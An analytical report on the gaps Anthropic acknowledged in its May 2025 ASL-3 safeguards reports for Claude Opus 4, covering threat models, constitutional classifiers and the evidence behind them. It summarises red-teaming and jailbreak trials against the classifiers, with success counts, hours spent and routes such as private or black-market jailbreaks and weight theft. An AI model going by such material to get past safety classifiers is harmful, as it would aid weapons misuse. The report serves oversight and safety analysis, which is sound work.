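# The gaps Anthropic acknowledged in its May 2025 ASL-3 safeguards reports

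## What is the ASL-3 Standard, and what did Anthropic publish when it activated it?

The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard is a set of protections that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, has promised to apply to any model that might seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic first applied it on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Alongside the model, it published two reports and an announcement in which it described the protections and claimed that they met the standard. It also acknowledged many gaps in these documents. Some controls were still preliminary, some test results came from earlier versions of the defences, and Anthropic had not set out to stop some attackers.

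### How the policy works

The ASL-3 Standard is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that bases the safeguards a model needs on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), or the activation report, describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level. The RSP names certain dangerous abilities, called Capability Thresholds, and requires a set of safeguards for each. Models below these thresholds need only the baseline safeguards, known as ASL-2.

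The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic STEM backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The worry is about small groups that would fail without expert help, more than state laboratories, which already have experts.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the higher standard applies when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore has to show that a model is safe enough for the lower standard, which explains much of what happened in May 2025.

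Anthropic has revised the policy several times. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023, version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, version 2.1 on 31 March 2025 and version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic's (2026) policy page. Version 2.2, which amended a footnote on insiders, took effect eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out, and Anthropic measured its protections against that version. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed on 24 February 2026.

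ASL-3 has two halves. The Deployment Standard concerns the model as customers use it, and requires Anthropic to make it robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Seven criteria spell this out:

- a map of the threats
- several layers of defence
- red-teaming, which means hiring or inviting people to attack the system
- rapid repair of whatever they break
- monitoring
- rules for trusted users
- equivalent protection where a partner company hosts the model

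The Security Standard requires Anthropic to keep a model's weights, the trained numbers that constitute it, "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines, beyond the developer's filters and monitoring, so a theft would bypass the safeguards required by the Deployment Standard. The criteria cover threat modelling, established security frameworks, audits and, again, partners' environments. ASL-3 raises Anthropic's aim from stopping opportunistic thieves, as under ASL-2, to stopping sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

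Anthropic trains all its models to refuse requests for help with CBRN weapons. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets around this training, and a universal jailbreak does so reliably across a whole domain of questions. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a technique that works only once would not help them much.

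The main new defence against jailbreaks is a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read what users send to Claude and what Claude produces in real time, and block a narrow class of harmful material. To build them, Anthropic's researchers first defined three categories of use: prohibited, possibly legitimate but close to the threat, and plainly legitimate. They then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to block the harmful exchanges and allow the rest.

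### Why the activation was provisional

Anthropic did not find that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It had lost confidence that it could show the opposite.

Anthropic had released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2 because it judged the model sufficiently far below the ASL-3 threshold. But it had noticed some improvement on proxy tasks, harmless exercises that stand in for steps of weapons work. After that launch, it decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections whether or not tests had shown them to be necessary. In the activation report, Anthropic says it wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice in running them.

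In one trial, Claude Opus 4 came close to the ASL-3 threshold. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, another group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an average score of 63%, plus or minus 13 points, for people using Claude Opus 4, and 25% for the control group. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, below the 2.8 times Anthropic had set as the threshold for this trial. With a control score of 25%, the threshold falls at a score of 70%, which is within the stated margin. All the participants still had critical failures. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released together with Opus 4, scored 42%, an uplift of 1.7 times.

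Other evidence pointed the same way but was inconclusive. Some outside red-teamers told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. After extended conversations with the model, Deloitte's biosecurity staff noted substantially increased risk in some steps toward a weapon, but also errors that would stop many would-be attackers in practice.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the test report that accompanied both models, called the use of ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action". The company kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and ruled out any need for ASL-4, the next level up. It wrote in the announcement that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

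Anthropic calls the step "precautionary" and presents it as early and voluntary, under a policy that lets it apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But by its own account, the policy requires the higher standard for any model that it cannot place sufficiently far below the threshold. Given the test results, Anthropic may not have had much choice.

Anthropic seems never to have settled whether Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3. In August 2025 it released a modest upgrade, Claude Opus 4.1, and the *System Card Addendum* (2025) again described ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic ran only voluntary automated tests on the upgrade, which was too small to trigger new full evaluations under the RSP. It also applied ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, and to Claude Opus 4.5.

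By February 2026, Anthropic was using a working rule to decide which models needed ASL-3. The Risk Report explains that Anthropic had required ASL-3 for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, although no one had conclusively established whether Opus 4 itself met the relevant threshold. Anthropic compared models using automated tests and reserved expensive trials with human participants for models below the frontier, where the results might show that a model didn't need ASL-3. It said only that its ASL-3 models as a group "potentially do meet" the threshold, with high uncertainty.

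Repeating the same tests would not remove Anthropic's reasons for uncertainty. Nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about how much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical feel for a procedure that a text cannot pass on. And the company has to test proxies because it cannot test the dangerous task itself. Soon after the launch, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported the activation at all. They do support Anthropic's claim that it could not rule out the danger, though they would not have supported a stronger claim that the danger existed.

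Second-hand accounts suggest that Anthropic has gone further with newer models. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, says the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed a successor threshold called CB-1, and gentic.news reports that the company judged Claude Mythos 5 to meet the same threshold. Unlike CBRN-3, CB-1 excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and requires that the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Judgments about those models under CB-1 don't show whether Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3.

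### The three documents of May 2025

The activation report, the general account, explains why Anthropic acted when it did and outlines the deployment measures. Its security section gives a threat model, a list of attack routes and a selection of the more than 100 new controls Anthropic says it added. For each half of the standard, a table matches Anthropic's measures to the criteria in the RSP, and an appendix reprints those criteria.

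Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers only the deployment half of the standard and argues in detail that the safeguards suffice. It begins with Anthropic's reading of the standard, describes the attackers Anthropic has in mind, presents its test results, and goes through seven ways an attacker might still get sustained help from the model. It ends with a plan for checking whether the argument continues to hold. Most of the frank passages about weak evidence are in this report.

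The public version of that report is redacted. Anthropic prepared the full text for internal use, as the RSP required, and withheld proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. The redactions remove central material on two of the seven criteria. In the public version, Anthropic states that the details of its threat modelling are internal only, and that it has documentation on models that run in partners' environments but does not share it.

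The announcement is a short post for a general readership. It adds little about how the protections work but is unusually clear about what they are not meant to do. The deployment measures are not meant to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons, defend against jailbreaks that are not universal, or withhold single, commonly available facts. Anthropic also says in the post that it still intended to improve its limits on outbound data, its defences against more sophisticated insiders, and its overall security posture.

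Anthropic does not appear to have published a security counterpart to the deployment safeguards report, in May 2025 or later. The public case for the Security Standard at the time was therefore one section of the activation report, where the company mentions audits, penetration tests and red-team exercises but does not give their results. Outsiders can at least dispute the numbers published for the deployment safeguards, but for security they have mostly a list of measures.

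The gap in publication has continued under version 3.0 of the RSP, in which periodic Risk Reports generally cover what the safeguards reports used to cover. The February 2026 Risk Report has a short appendix on the security of model weights, with an overview and ten notable controls. In the same document, Anthropic explained that it had found the earlier policy's specific lists of required controls too rigid. It kept ASL-3 as a name for a level of protection, defined by the same two broad aims.

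### Four kinds of admission

In this report, an acknowledged gap is something that Anthropic itself described in May 2025 as preliminary, incomplete, uncertain, out of scope or due for improvement. The term excludes failures that came to light later, even serious ones such as the absence of classifiers from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The acknowledged gaps are of four kinds, each of which calls for a different remedy.

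*Unfinished controls* are measures that Anthropic had put in place but not completed. The clearest case is egress bandwidth control, a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so with a low enough limit, stealing them would take a long time and the thief would be more likely to be caught. Anthropic called its version "preliminary" and wrote that it expected to reach sufficiently low limits over time. Anthropic can close a gap like this through engineering work and state in a later report whether it has done so.

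*Provisional judgements* are decisions that Anthropic made under uncertainty and reserved the right to revise. One is the decision to activate ASL-3. Another is the assumption that an amateur needs a model's help over weeks or months. Anthropic conceded that someone might instead get a good plan in a short session and carry it out alone. It said that it had no confident view of how likely this was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. Resolving that uncertainty requires better knowledge of how attackers would work rather than more engineering.

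*Limits of evidence* are gaps where Anthropic's tests did not quite cover what it needed to know. In its public red-teaming challenge, people attacked an earlier set of classifiers, trained to block questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers at launch were different and smaller, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust than the results implied. The protection here may be perfectly good, but proof is lacking, and a new test could supply it.

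*Exclusions from scope* are threats that the standard, or Anthropic's application of it, deliberately leaves out. On the security side, for example, the RSP excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. An exclusion lasts until Anthropic changes its policy, however well the safeguards work.

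Some of the gaps Anthropic acknowledged are both exclusions and unfinished controls. For example, the classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch, although the threshold covers all four CBRN types. Anthropic was already evaluating whether to extend the classifiers to some of the other types.

Anthropic claims in both reports that it complied with its policy. It states that its measures make the model robust to persistent misuse, as the Deployment Standard requires, and it matches its security controls to each criterion of the Security Standard. Acknowledging these gaps is not by itself an admission that it broke the policy. Anthropic disclaims "total assurance", but the standard does not require that. The policy requires rapid repair of jailbreaks, which implies that some will succeed, and a promise to stop most attackers allows for a few who get through.

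Even so, an admission can count against Anthropic's claim of compliance if it concerns something a criterion requires. The red-teaming criterion, for instance, requires Anthropic to demonstrate that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously dangerous help from any generally accessible system. Results from an earlier set of classifiers provide only part of that evidence, and Anthropic needed its tests of the release candidate and its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks they report) to provide the rest. Safeguards with an admitted gap may also satisfy version 2.2 of the policy but fall short of what the company had promised in 2023 or 2024. Anthropic also made the claim of compliance itself, and its own executives approved the safeguards based on a reading of "robust" that the company acknowledges is not the only reasonable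 one.

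## What did Anthropic take the deployment standard to require, and which threats did that leave less protected?

The Deployment Standard requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous capabilities, but the policy does not quantify how robust. Anthropic had to interpret the phrase before it could argue that its safeguards were sufficient. It chose a fairly modest interpretation, which was to identify the most likely ways an AI model could help someone obtain a weapon and put serious obstacles in the way. This allowed Anthropic to leave aside most of the threats that its safeguards covered less well in May 2025.

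### How "robust" became "significant obstacles"

In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic claims that a numerical target was not feasible. Nobody had shown empirically that AI helps people build CBRN weapons, and there were no real-world statistics from which to estimate the chance of an attack or the expected damage, so a target expressed as an annual probability of catastrophe would have been guesswork.

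Anthropic therefore adopted a "largely qualitative" interpretation, under which it must identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and place significant obstacles on those paths. It counts only the harm that capable AI adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools they had in 2023. This baseline is stricter than the policy's red-teaming criterion, which requires a comparison only with "other available tools", because a model released in 2025 adds more to the tools of 2023 than to those of 2025.

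When Anthropic wrote the commitment, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. Anthropic believes the standard was meant to end that situation, which it considers by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse. It argues that its classifiers and the measures around them have made universal jailbreaks much harder to develop or obtain, and concludes that it has met the standard.

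That conclusion is comparative, and an attacker's job can become significantly harder while the remaining risk is still too high. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the purpose of the required safeguards is to reduce risk to acceptable levels. To show that they had done so, Anthropic would need some estimate of the remaining risk, and it had said at the outset that it could not make one with confidence. Any developer would have had the same difficulty in 2025, but without that estimate the conclusion depends heavily on the word "significant", which Anthropic does not define.

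### The stricter readings

Anthropic concedes that others could reasonably read the standard more strictly. One stricter reading would require Anthropic to guard against any path to harm, including very unlikely ones that might be much harder to block. Another would require safeguards that are 100% effective against the threats it has identified. Anthropic rejects both readings because the text of the policy does not demand them and because they would conflict with the policy's philosophy that risk governance should be "proportional" and "iterative".

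The policy's wording is a good argument against demanding perfection, because its criteria for repair and monitoring presuppose that some defences will fail. The press did not present the safeguards as perfect either. At launch, Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that each layer might be imperfect but that together they would "prevent most threats".

The same argument is much weaker as a case against broader coverage. Provisions for repair deal with what happens when a defence fails on a path Anthropic is guarding, but they don't settle which paths it should guard. The threat modelling criterion bears on that choice, because it requires Anthropic to make a "compelling case" that it has sufficiently mapped the threats and the routes to catastrophic misuse. "Sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, but the criterion doesn't limit the map to the most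 likely routes. The repair criterion is also stricter than Anthropic's summary suggests, because it requires Anthropic to fix any compromise promptly enough that the system as a whole doesn't meaningfully increase an adversary's ability to cause catastrophe.

Anthropic also appeals to proportionality, but the policy's introduction explains "proportional" mainly as matching safeguards to models, with the most stringent protections for the models that pose the greatest risk. Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic placed in the stricter class. The company also writes that it weighed risks and benefits when it developed the standards. If it weighs the burden of safeguards again when deciding what a standard means, it counts that burden twice. The policy does describe deployment standards in general as a balance between beneficial use and catastrophic misuse, which gives Anthropic some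 grounds for considering the burden. But the public report doesn't identify the "extraordinarily restrictive measures" that a stricter reading would involve, or estimate how burdensome they would be, so readers can't judge whether they would be disproportionate.

"Iterative" helps Anthropic even less. In the policy, it means that the company will keep measuring its models and adjust the safeguards to match. That is a good reason to expect better safeguards later, but it does not relax the requirements for the first release, because the policy commits Anthropic to restricting deployment if it cannot show that the safeguards meet the standard.

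A more serious weakness is that Anthropic argues only against extreme alternatives, although its own policy offered a middle position. When Anthropic tests whether a model needs ASL-3 at all, it must map the "most likely and consequential" threat models and make a compelling case that no threat it has left out poses substantial risk. A safeguards standard built the same way would consider how bad an attack could be as well as how likely it is, and would require some argument that the remaining risk is small. It would not require perfect defences or protection against every remote possibility.

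Anthropic had no duty to apply this test here, since it belongs to a different stage of the process, but it comes close in places. In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic writes that its assumptions about attackers are highly likely to capture "the bulk of the risk", but it doesn't say how much risk remains.

### The threats outside the main case

In arguing that its safeguards suffice, Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs sustained help from the model and wants the kind of weapon the classifiers were built to block. It acknowledges that its protection is lower where either assumption fails.

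Anthropic's primary analysis leaves out short interactions because it assumes that the model's help would be sustained. Anthropic reasons that a realistic project would take weeks or months, and that someone with so much time would benefit far more from repeated advice than from a brief exchange. This is plausible, but it does not show that a brief exchange is harmless. As a fallback, Anthropic says that its classifiers try to block every use of concern, however brief, and that most jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. It accepts that it is harder to be sure how much the safeguards reduce risk from short interactions.

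Non-universal jailbreaks get less attention because of the same assumption. Anthropic notes, though, that universality and quality are matters of degree, and that a jailbreak is more useful to an attacker the more questions it covers and the less it degrades the answers. Deciding which jailbreaks matter therefore depends partly on judgement. Anthropic says that by February 2026 the bug bounty also offered some payment for non-universal jailbreaks, mainly to keep people taking part.

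The exclusion of single, commonly available facts is the easiest of these to defend. An attacker can find such facts elsewhere, so blocking them would inconvenience students and researchers for little gain in safety. The activation report adds that the measures often block questions about them anyway.

The assumption about which weapon an attacker will choose is more problematic. Anthropic's argument assumes that attackers pursue the weapons routes it has prioritised, so it does not show that the safeguards suffice against those who pursue other routes. An attacker who fails on a well-guarded route might turn to another. Anthropic responds that the other routes are less likely, but it admits that it is uncertain about its ranking of the routes.

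The Deployment Standard applies to whichever capability triggered it, in this case help with CBRN weapons, so the exclusion of other harms follows from the policy rather than from Anthropic's reading of "robust". Version 2.2 lists serious cyber operations only as a capability to investigate, with no fixed threshold or required safeguards, although the 2023 policy had included cyber misuse in its red-teaming requirements. Ordinary usage rules and refusal training still applied to harms outside CBRN.

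### Four kinds of weapon, classifiers for one

The CBRN-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers covered only biological ones at launch. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote to the activation report, which a reader of the announcement could easily have missed. In the main text, Anthropic describes classifiers trained on "CBRN-related" examples to block harmful CBRN information.

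The announcement explained the narrow scope in a footnote. AI for Less Suffering, a website that reproduces passages from the announcement, quotes Anthropic's belief that biological weapons "account for the vast majority of the risk". Anthropic did not publish the analysis behind that judgement. It had already trained experimental classifiers on chemical weapons for its public red-teaming challenge, so the narrow scope probably reflected Anthropic's priorities more than a limit of the technique.

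For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, neither report describes a real-time barrier comparable to the one for biology. Claude was still trained to refuse such requests, but Anthropic wrote that publicly known universal jailbreaks could get around refusal training in most AI models of the time. It had defined the purpose of the Deployment Standard as ending that situation. The claim of compliance therefore depends on the modest reading, in which the standard requires obstacles on the likeliest paths. Classifiers for biology may be enough under that reading if biology accounts for nearly all the likelihood, but they are not enough if the standard requires robustness for each kind of weapon that the threshold names.

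Anthropic gave a fuller defence in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it narrowed its analysis from CBRN to chemical and biological weapons. It argued that knowledge can do much more to speed up work on those two, while access to materials holds back radiological and nuclear projects. An AI model supplies knowledge, so it is sensible to expect less uplift from it where materials are the main obstacle. Anthropic added that it was working with the US Department of Energy to make sure it modelled nuclear risks adequately.

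The reasoning about materials doesn't cover chemical weapons, which Anthropic groups with biological ones. Anthropic gives chemical weapons lower priority because it believes an attacker would need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give others a chance to detect the campaign. Biological agents with pandemic potential have no such limit, and Anthropic prioritises them "for the time being". This is a reasonable argument about catastrophe, but CBRN-3 in version 2.2 concerns significant help with CBRN weapons and sets no minimum number of casualties.

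The February 2026 Risk Report doesn't say when coverage widened, if it did. In it, Anthropic describes its refusal lines as "quite broad" on the relevant topics, and its contractors were searching for jailbreaks relevant to chemical as well as biological weapons. But bug bounty participants still tested the classifiers against eight biological questions, and Anthropic called exempt customers "bio-classifier-exempt organizations". In August 2026, The Next Web still described the blocking classifiers as a defence against biological weapons. Anthropic may have done more work on the other types of weapon than these documents reveal, but they don't show that it closed the gap it acknowledged in May 2025.

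### Seven ways to get sustained help

Under its two assumptions, Anthropic considers seven ways an attacker might get lasting help from the model. It does not assign a probability to any of them. The table gives its verbal judgements from May 2025 and from the Risk Report nine months later.

| How the attacker gets help | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | Most salient and likely route; such jailbreaks should rarely be available | Still the most likely route; such jailbreaks are rare |
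| Finds a private universal jailbreak | Unlikely | Plausible, but extensive testing finds few |
| Gets a private jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Exploits a trusted-user exemption | Unlikely | Unlikely, "though not implausible" |
| Steals the model weights | Very challenging for the vast majority of attackers | Very challenging for the majority of attackers |
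| Uses a stolen model that another attacker has released | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Asks harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Much of the argument about private jailbreaks depends on who finds them first. Anthropic expects to fix any jailbreak it learns about, so an attacker who wanted weeks of help would have to find a working technique well before bug bounty participants, other testers and people who post jailbreaks publicly. A black-market buyer would also need a seller who keeps the technique from Anthropic, and would risk detection during the purchase. The argument is reasonable as long as many people are searching and fixes are quick.

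Some of the later wording is more cautious. Anthropic called a private discovery "plausible" rather than "unlikely", qualified its statement about exemptions, and referred to a majority of thieves rather than the "vast" majority. It also expected to grant more exemptions over time. The Risk Report has an eighth variant, whose description Anthropic redacted entirely.

Anthropic lists individually unlikely routes but doesn't estimate their combined risk, even though an attacker needs only one to work. It couldn't have done this precisely, because it had no probabilities for the routes and they are related. For example, a technique that one person finds privately may later be sold or become public.

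The list also gives much more space to attackers' actions than to Anthropic's own possible failures. A footnote in the deployment safeguards report covers periods when the output classifiers are down and harmful questions get answers. Anthropic considered this somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, but worse, and expected it to be rare. The lapse on its human-feedback platforms was a failure of this kind, and nobody needed a jailbreak to benefit from it. The Next Web dates the lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, and eleven months is a long time for an event Anthropic expected to be rare. The comparison with an outage is limited, though, because the people with access were contractors rather than the general public.

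### Do novices need weeks of help?

Outsiders cannot properly check the assumption on which most of this depends, because Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely. It disclosed only that the work demands knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and a wider group of experts at a meeting of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It said they stressed that AI could contribute to the risk mostly by helping with long processes that involve repeated interactions.

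The secrecy is easy to justify, since a detailed account of where amateurs get stuck would help them. But the public can see only a conclusion and a list of advisers. To test the claim that a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks, a critic would have to know which weapons Anthropic had in mind, which steps are difficult, and how much of the difficulty a written plan could remove. The policy requires a "compelling case" on threat modelling, and only people with access to the internal documents can judge whether Anthropic made one.

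An appendix to Anthropic's deployment safeguards report contains some relevant evidence, though Anthropic collected it for another purpose. It describes a trial in which 24 people with STEM backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search tools, another also had a model without safeguards, and a third had a guarded model and a jailbreak that an expert had developed. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which performed about equally.

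Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak badly degraded the model's answers. But the trial is also evidence about short interactions, because people who used an unguarded model for two days, rather than weeks, produced noticeably better plans. In the scenario Anthropic had set aside, a novice gets a better plan from brief access and then carries it out alone. The trial did not test whether a novice could carry out the plan. In the similar trial of Claude Opus 4, every plan still contained critical failures.

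The result for the jailbroken model weakly supports Anthropic's fallback argument that the safeguards help even when the attacker needs little time. Each group had only eight members, so a modest benefit from the jailbreak could easily have gone undetected. Technical problems also led Anthropic to give the jailbreak group an extra day, and the company warned against applying the result to all jailbreaks.

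A randomised trial published in February 2026 came closer to answering the practical half of the question. In a physical laboratory, 153 novices attempted biology tasks over several weeks, some with language models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Those with the models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole sequence. Since weeks of access gave so little measurable advantage, a single session would presumably have given less, which is mildly reassuring about short interactions with models of that generation. The trial doesn't confirm that sustained help, rather than brief help, makes novices dangerous, because it didn't compare long access with short, and sustained help didn't clearly work either.

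Newer models may also weaken the assumption, because Anthropic counts the help an attacker needs in queries, and a more capable model can do more with each one. One of Anthropic's automated virology tests measures whether a model can complete a long process from end to end, including designing the workflow. Anthropic reports a score of 0.912 for Claude Opus 4.6, against 0.635 for Claude Sonnet 4 and an ASL-3 threshold of 0.8. The test cannot establish what a novice would achieve in a laboratory, but it suggests that "dozens of queries" is a less stable measure of danger than it was when people mostly asked chatbots one question at a time.

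In May 2025 Anthropic promised to keep reassessing how long an attacker needs access to a model, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex their task is. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic repeated the assumption in very similar words and still had no confident view on short interactions, which were the main uncertainty.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the news outlet WDBO, unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic made its 2025 argument without such cases. Because the company disrupted the activity, the cases can't establish how much help those actors would have needed to succeed.

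## What was unfinished or untested in the real-time classifiers?

Anthropic's case for its deployment safeguards depends on the classifiers making universal jailbreaks hard to find. In the activation report, Anthropic calls the classifiers "central" to the ASL-3 deployment protections and also "a first step". By May 2025 it had tested the general method heavily but had much less evidence about the particular classifiers it deployed with Claude Opus 4.

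### How the classifiers work

Anthropic calls its written list of prohibited, borderline and permitted uses a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to turn such a list into a filter. A helpful-only model, a version of Claude not trained to refuse, writes questions across the categories and answers them. The researchers multiply these examples by translating and rephrasing them, and add a pool of harmless text. They then fine-tune an existing language model, training it further to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. They found it essential to spell out the permitted uses, because otherwise the classifier blocks too much.

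The launch design had an input classifier that read the user's prompt and an output classifier that read Claude's answer as it appeared. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier used the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system cut the answer off as soon as one estimate passed a fixed threshold, because it couldn't take back text that the user had already seen.

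Lowering a classifier's threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless work. A better classifier eases this trade-off, but the simplest way to get one is to build it from a larger model, which costs more to run. Anthropic therefore has to balance robustness, false alarms and cost, and most of the gaps it acknowledged in the classifiers concern one of these.

### What Anthropic admitted at launch

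Anthropic wrote in the activation report that no classifier is perfect, and that its bug bounty and other red-teaming had already revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", which it had effective ways to fix. It called false positives, the harmless exchanges that a classifier blocks by mistake, "inevitable". It said the classifiers increased the computation needed for each answer, though only moderately in tests before launch. It also acknowledged that the output classifiers could suffer outages.

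Anthropic listed five improvements that it had already started to make:

- automated red-teaming, in which a language model invents new attacks
- better policy training
- more synthetic training data
- more capable underlying models
- feedback from customers

It didn't attach dates or targets to any of them, and it didn't explain what "policy training" meant.

These admissions are ordinary for a new filter. It is more awkward for Anthropic that its most detailed figures on how often determined people get past a filter came from different classifiers.

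### Red-teaming on earlier systems

Anthropic ran two large trials before launch. In the first, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractical.

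The second trial, a public challenge in February 2025, tested a newer set of classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort over seven days. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that the four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average.

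The 339 participants may not include everyone who tried. In its post, Anthropic gives the same number for participants and for people who passed the first question, so it seems to have counted only those who had already beaten the classifiers once. If so, the success rate among everyone who tried would be lower than four in 339.

The timing is less reassuring, because nobody cleared the challenge in the first five days and then four people did in the last two. The challenge ended just as participants were starting to succeed, so the count leaves out anyone who would have needed three weeks. The 50-hour average also covers only people who finished within the week. And 50 hours is not much for an attacker whose project takes weeks or months, as Anthropic assumes. The main obstacles for such a person would be the skill required and the chance that someone else reports the same jailbreak first.

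Participants had help that a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The successful attackers relied heavily on the grader. The sixth question took them at least 40 rounds of feedback, and the last took at least three hours even after they had the other seven answers. A real attacker could check an answer only by trying it out, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also judged that only one of the four had found a truly universal jailbreak and that a second was borderline.

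Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed system might do worse than the one in the challenge. The production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and both differences would tend to weaken them. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes, the larger ones generally caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false positives.

However, better training can make up for smaller size. Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers let through fewer of the first trial's attacks than the prototype had, and refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic instead of 44%. They caution that those attacks weren't designed to beat the improved classifiers, so the comparison may overstate how well the new classifiers work.

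Anthropic named two more limits. First, some questions are much easier to get answered than others. In the first trial, only four reports succeeded on the most resistant question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. If real attackers need answers to questions like the easy ones, the classifiers will protect less well than the trials suggest. The results of the public challenge can't show whether they do, because it was about chemistry and the deployed classifiers covered biology. Second, few AI products had such classifiers in early 2025, so attackers had had little practice against them.

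Anthropic described the human red-teaming of the classifiers it was about to release but gave no figures, such as the number of participants, hours or attempts. Red-teamers had found several methods that extracted relevant information, usually but not always in a badly degraded form.

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported figures that probably fill this gap. They come from tests of a "last-generation" system with separate input and output classifiers. Red-teamers sent it about 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, which the researchers define as attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and the red-teamers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average.

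This system looks very similar to the one launched with Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say it was the same one. It guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, as the classifiers in Anthropic's pre-launch bounty did, and its output classifier was a small model. If it was the same system or a closely related one, Anthropic's warning in May 2025 was justified, because 27 hours is about half the average in the public challenge. The comparison is rough, since the questions and the way of counting hours differed. Anthropic's own summary of the research mentions one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers but not these four.

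### Do jailbreaks spoil the answers?

Anthropic also argued that attackers who do get through receive worse answers, because the tricks that fool a classifier tend to confuse the model as well. Part of its evidence comes from the public challenge. The grader used a rubric for each question, a list of details that often appear in a helpful-only model's answers, and gave points for the details an answer contained. Anthropic published the average scores below, and the percentages follow from them:

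| Question | Helpful-only model | Successful jailbreaks | Jailbreaks as a share of helpful-only | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 62% | 4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 109% | 4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 70% | 3 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 6.2 | 75% | 6 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 59% | 5 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 63% | 4 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% | 4 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 69% | 5 |

Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only score was "consistently much higher" than the jailbreak score, but on question 2 the helpful-only score was lower, at 4.4 against 4.8. On the other seven questions, the jailbreak score was 59% to 75% of the helpful-only average.

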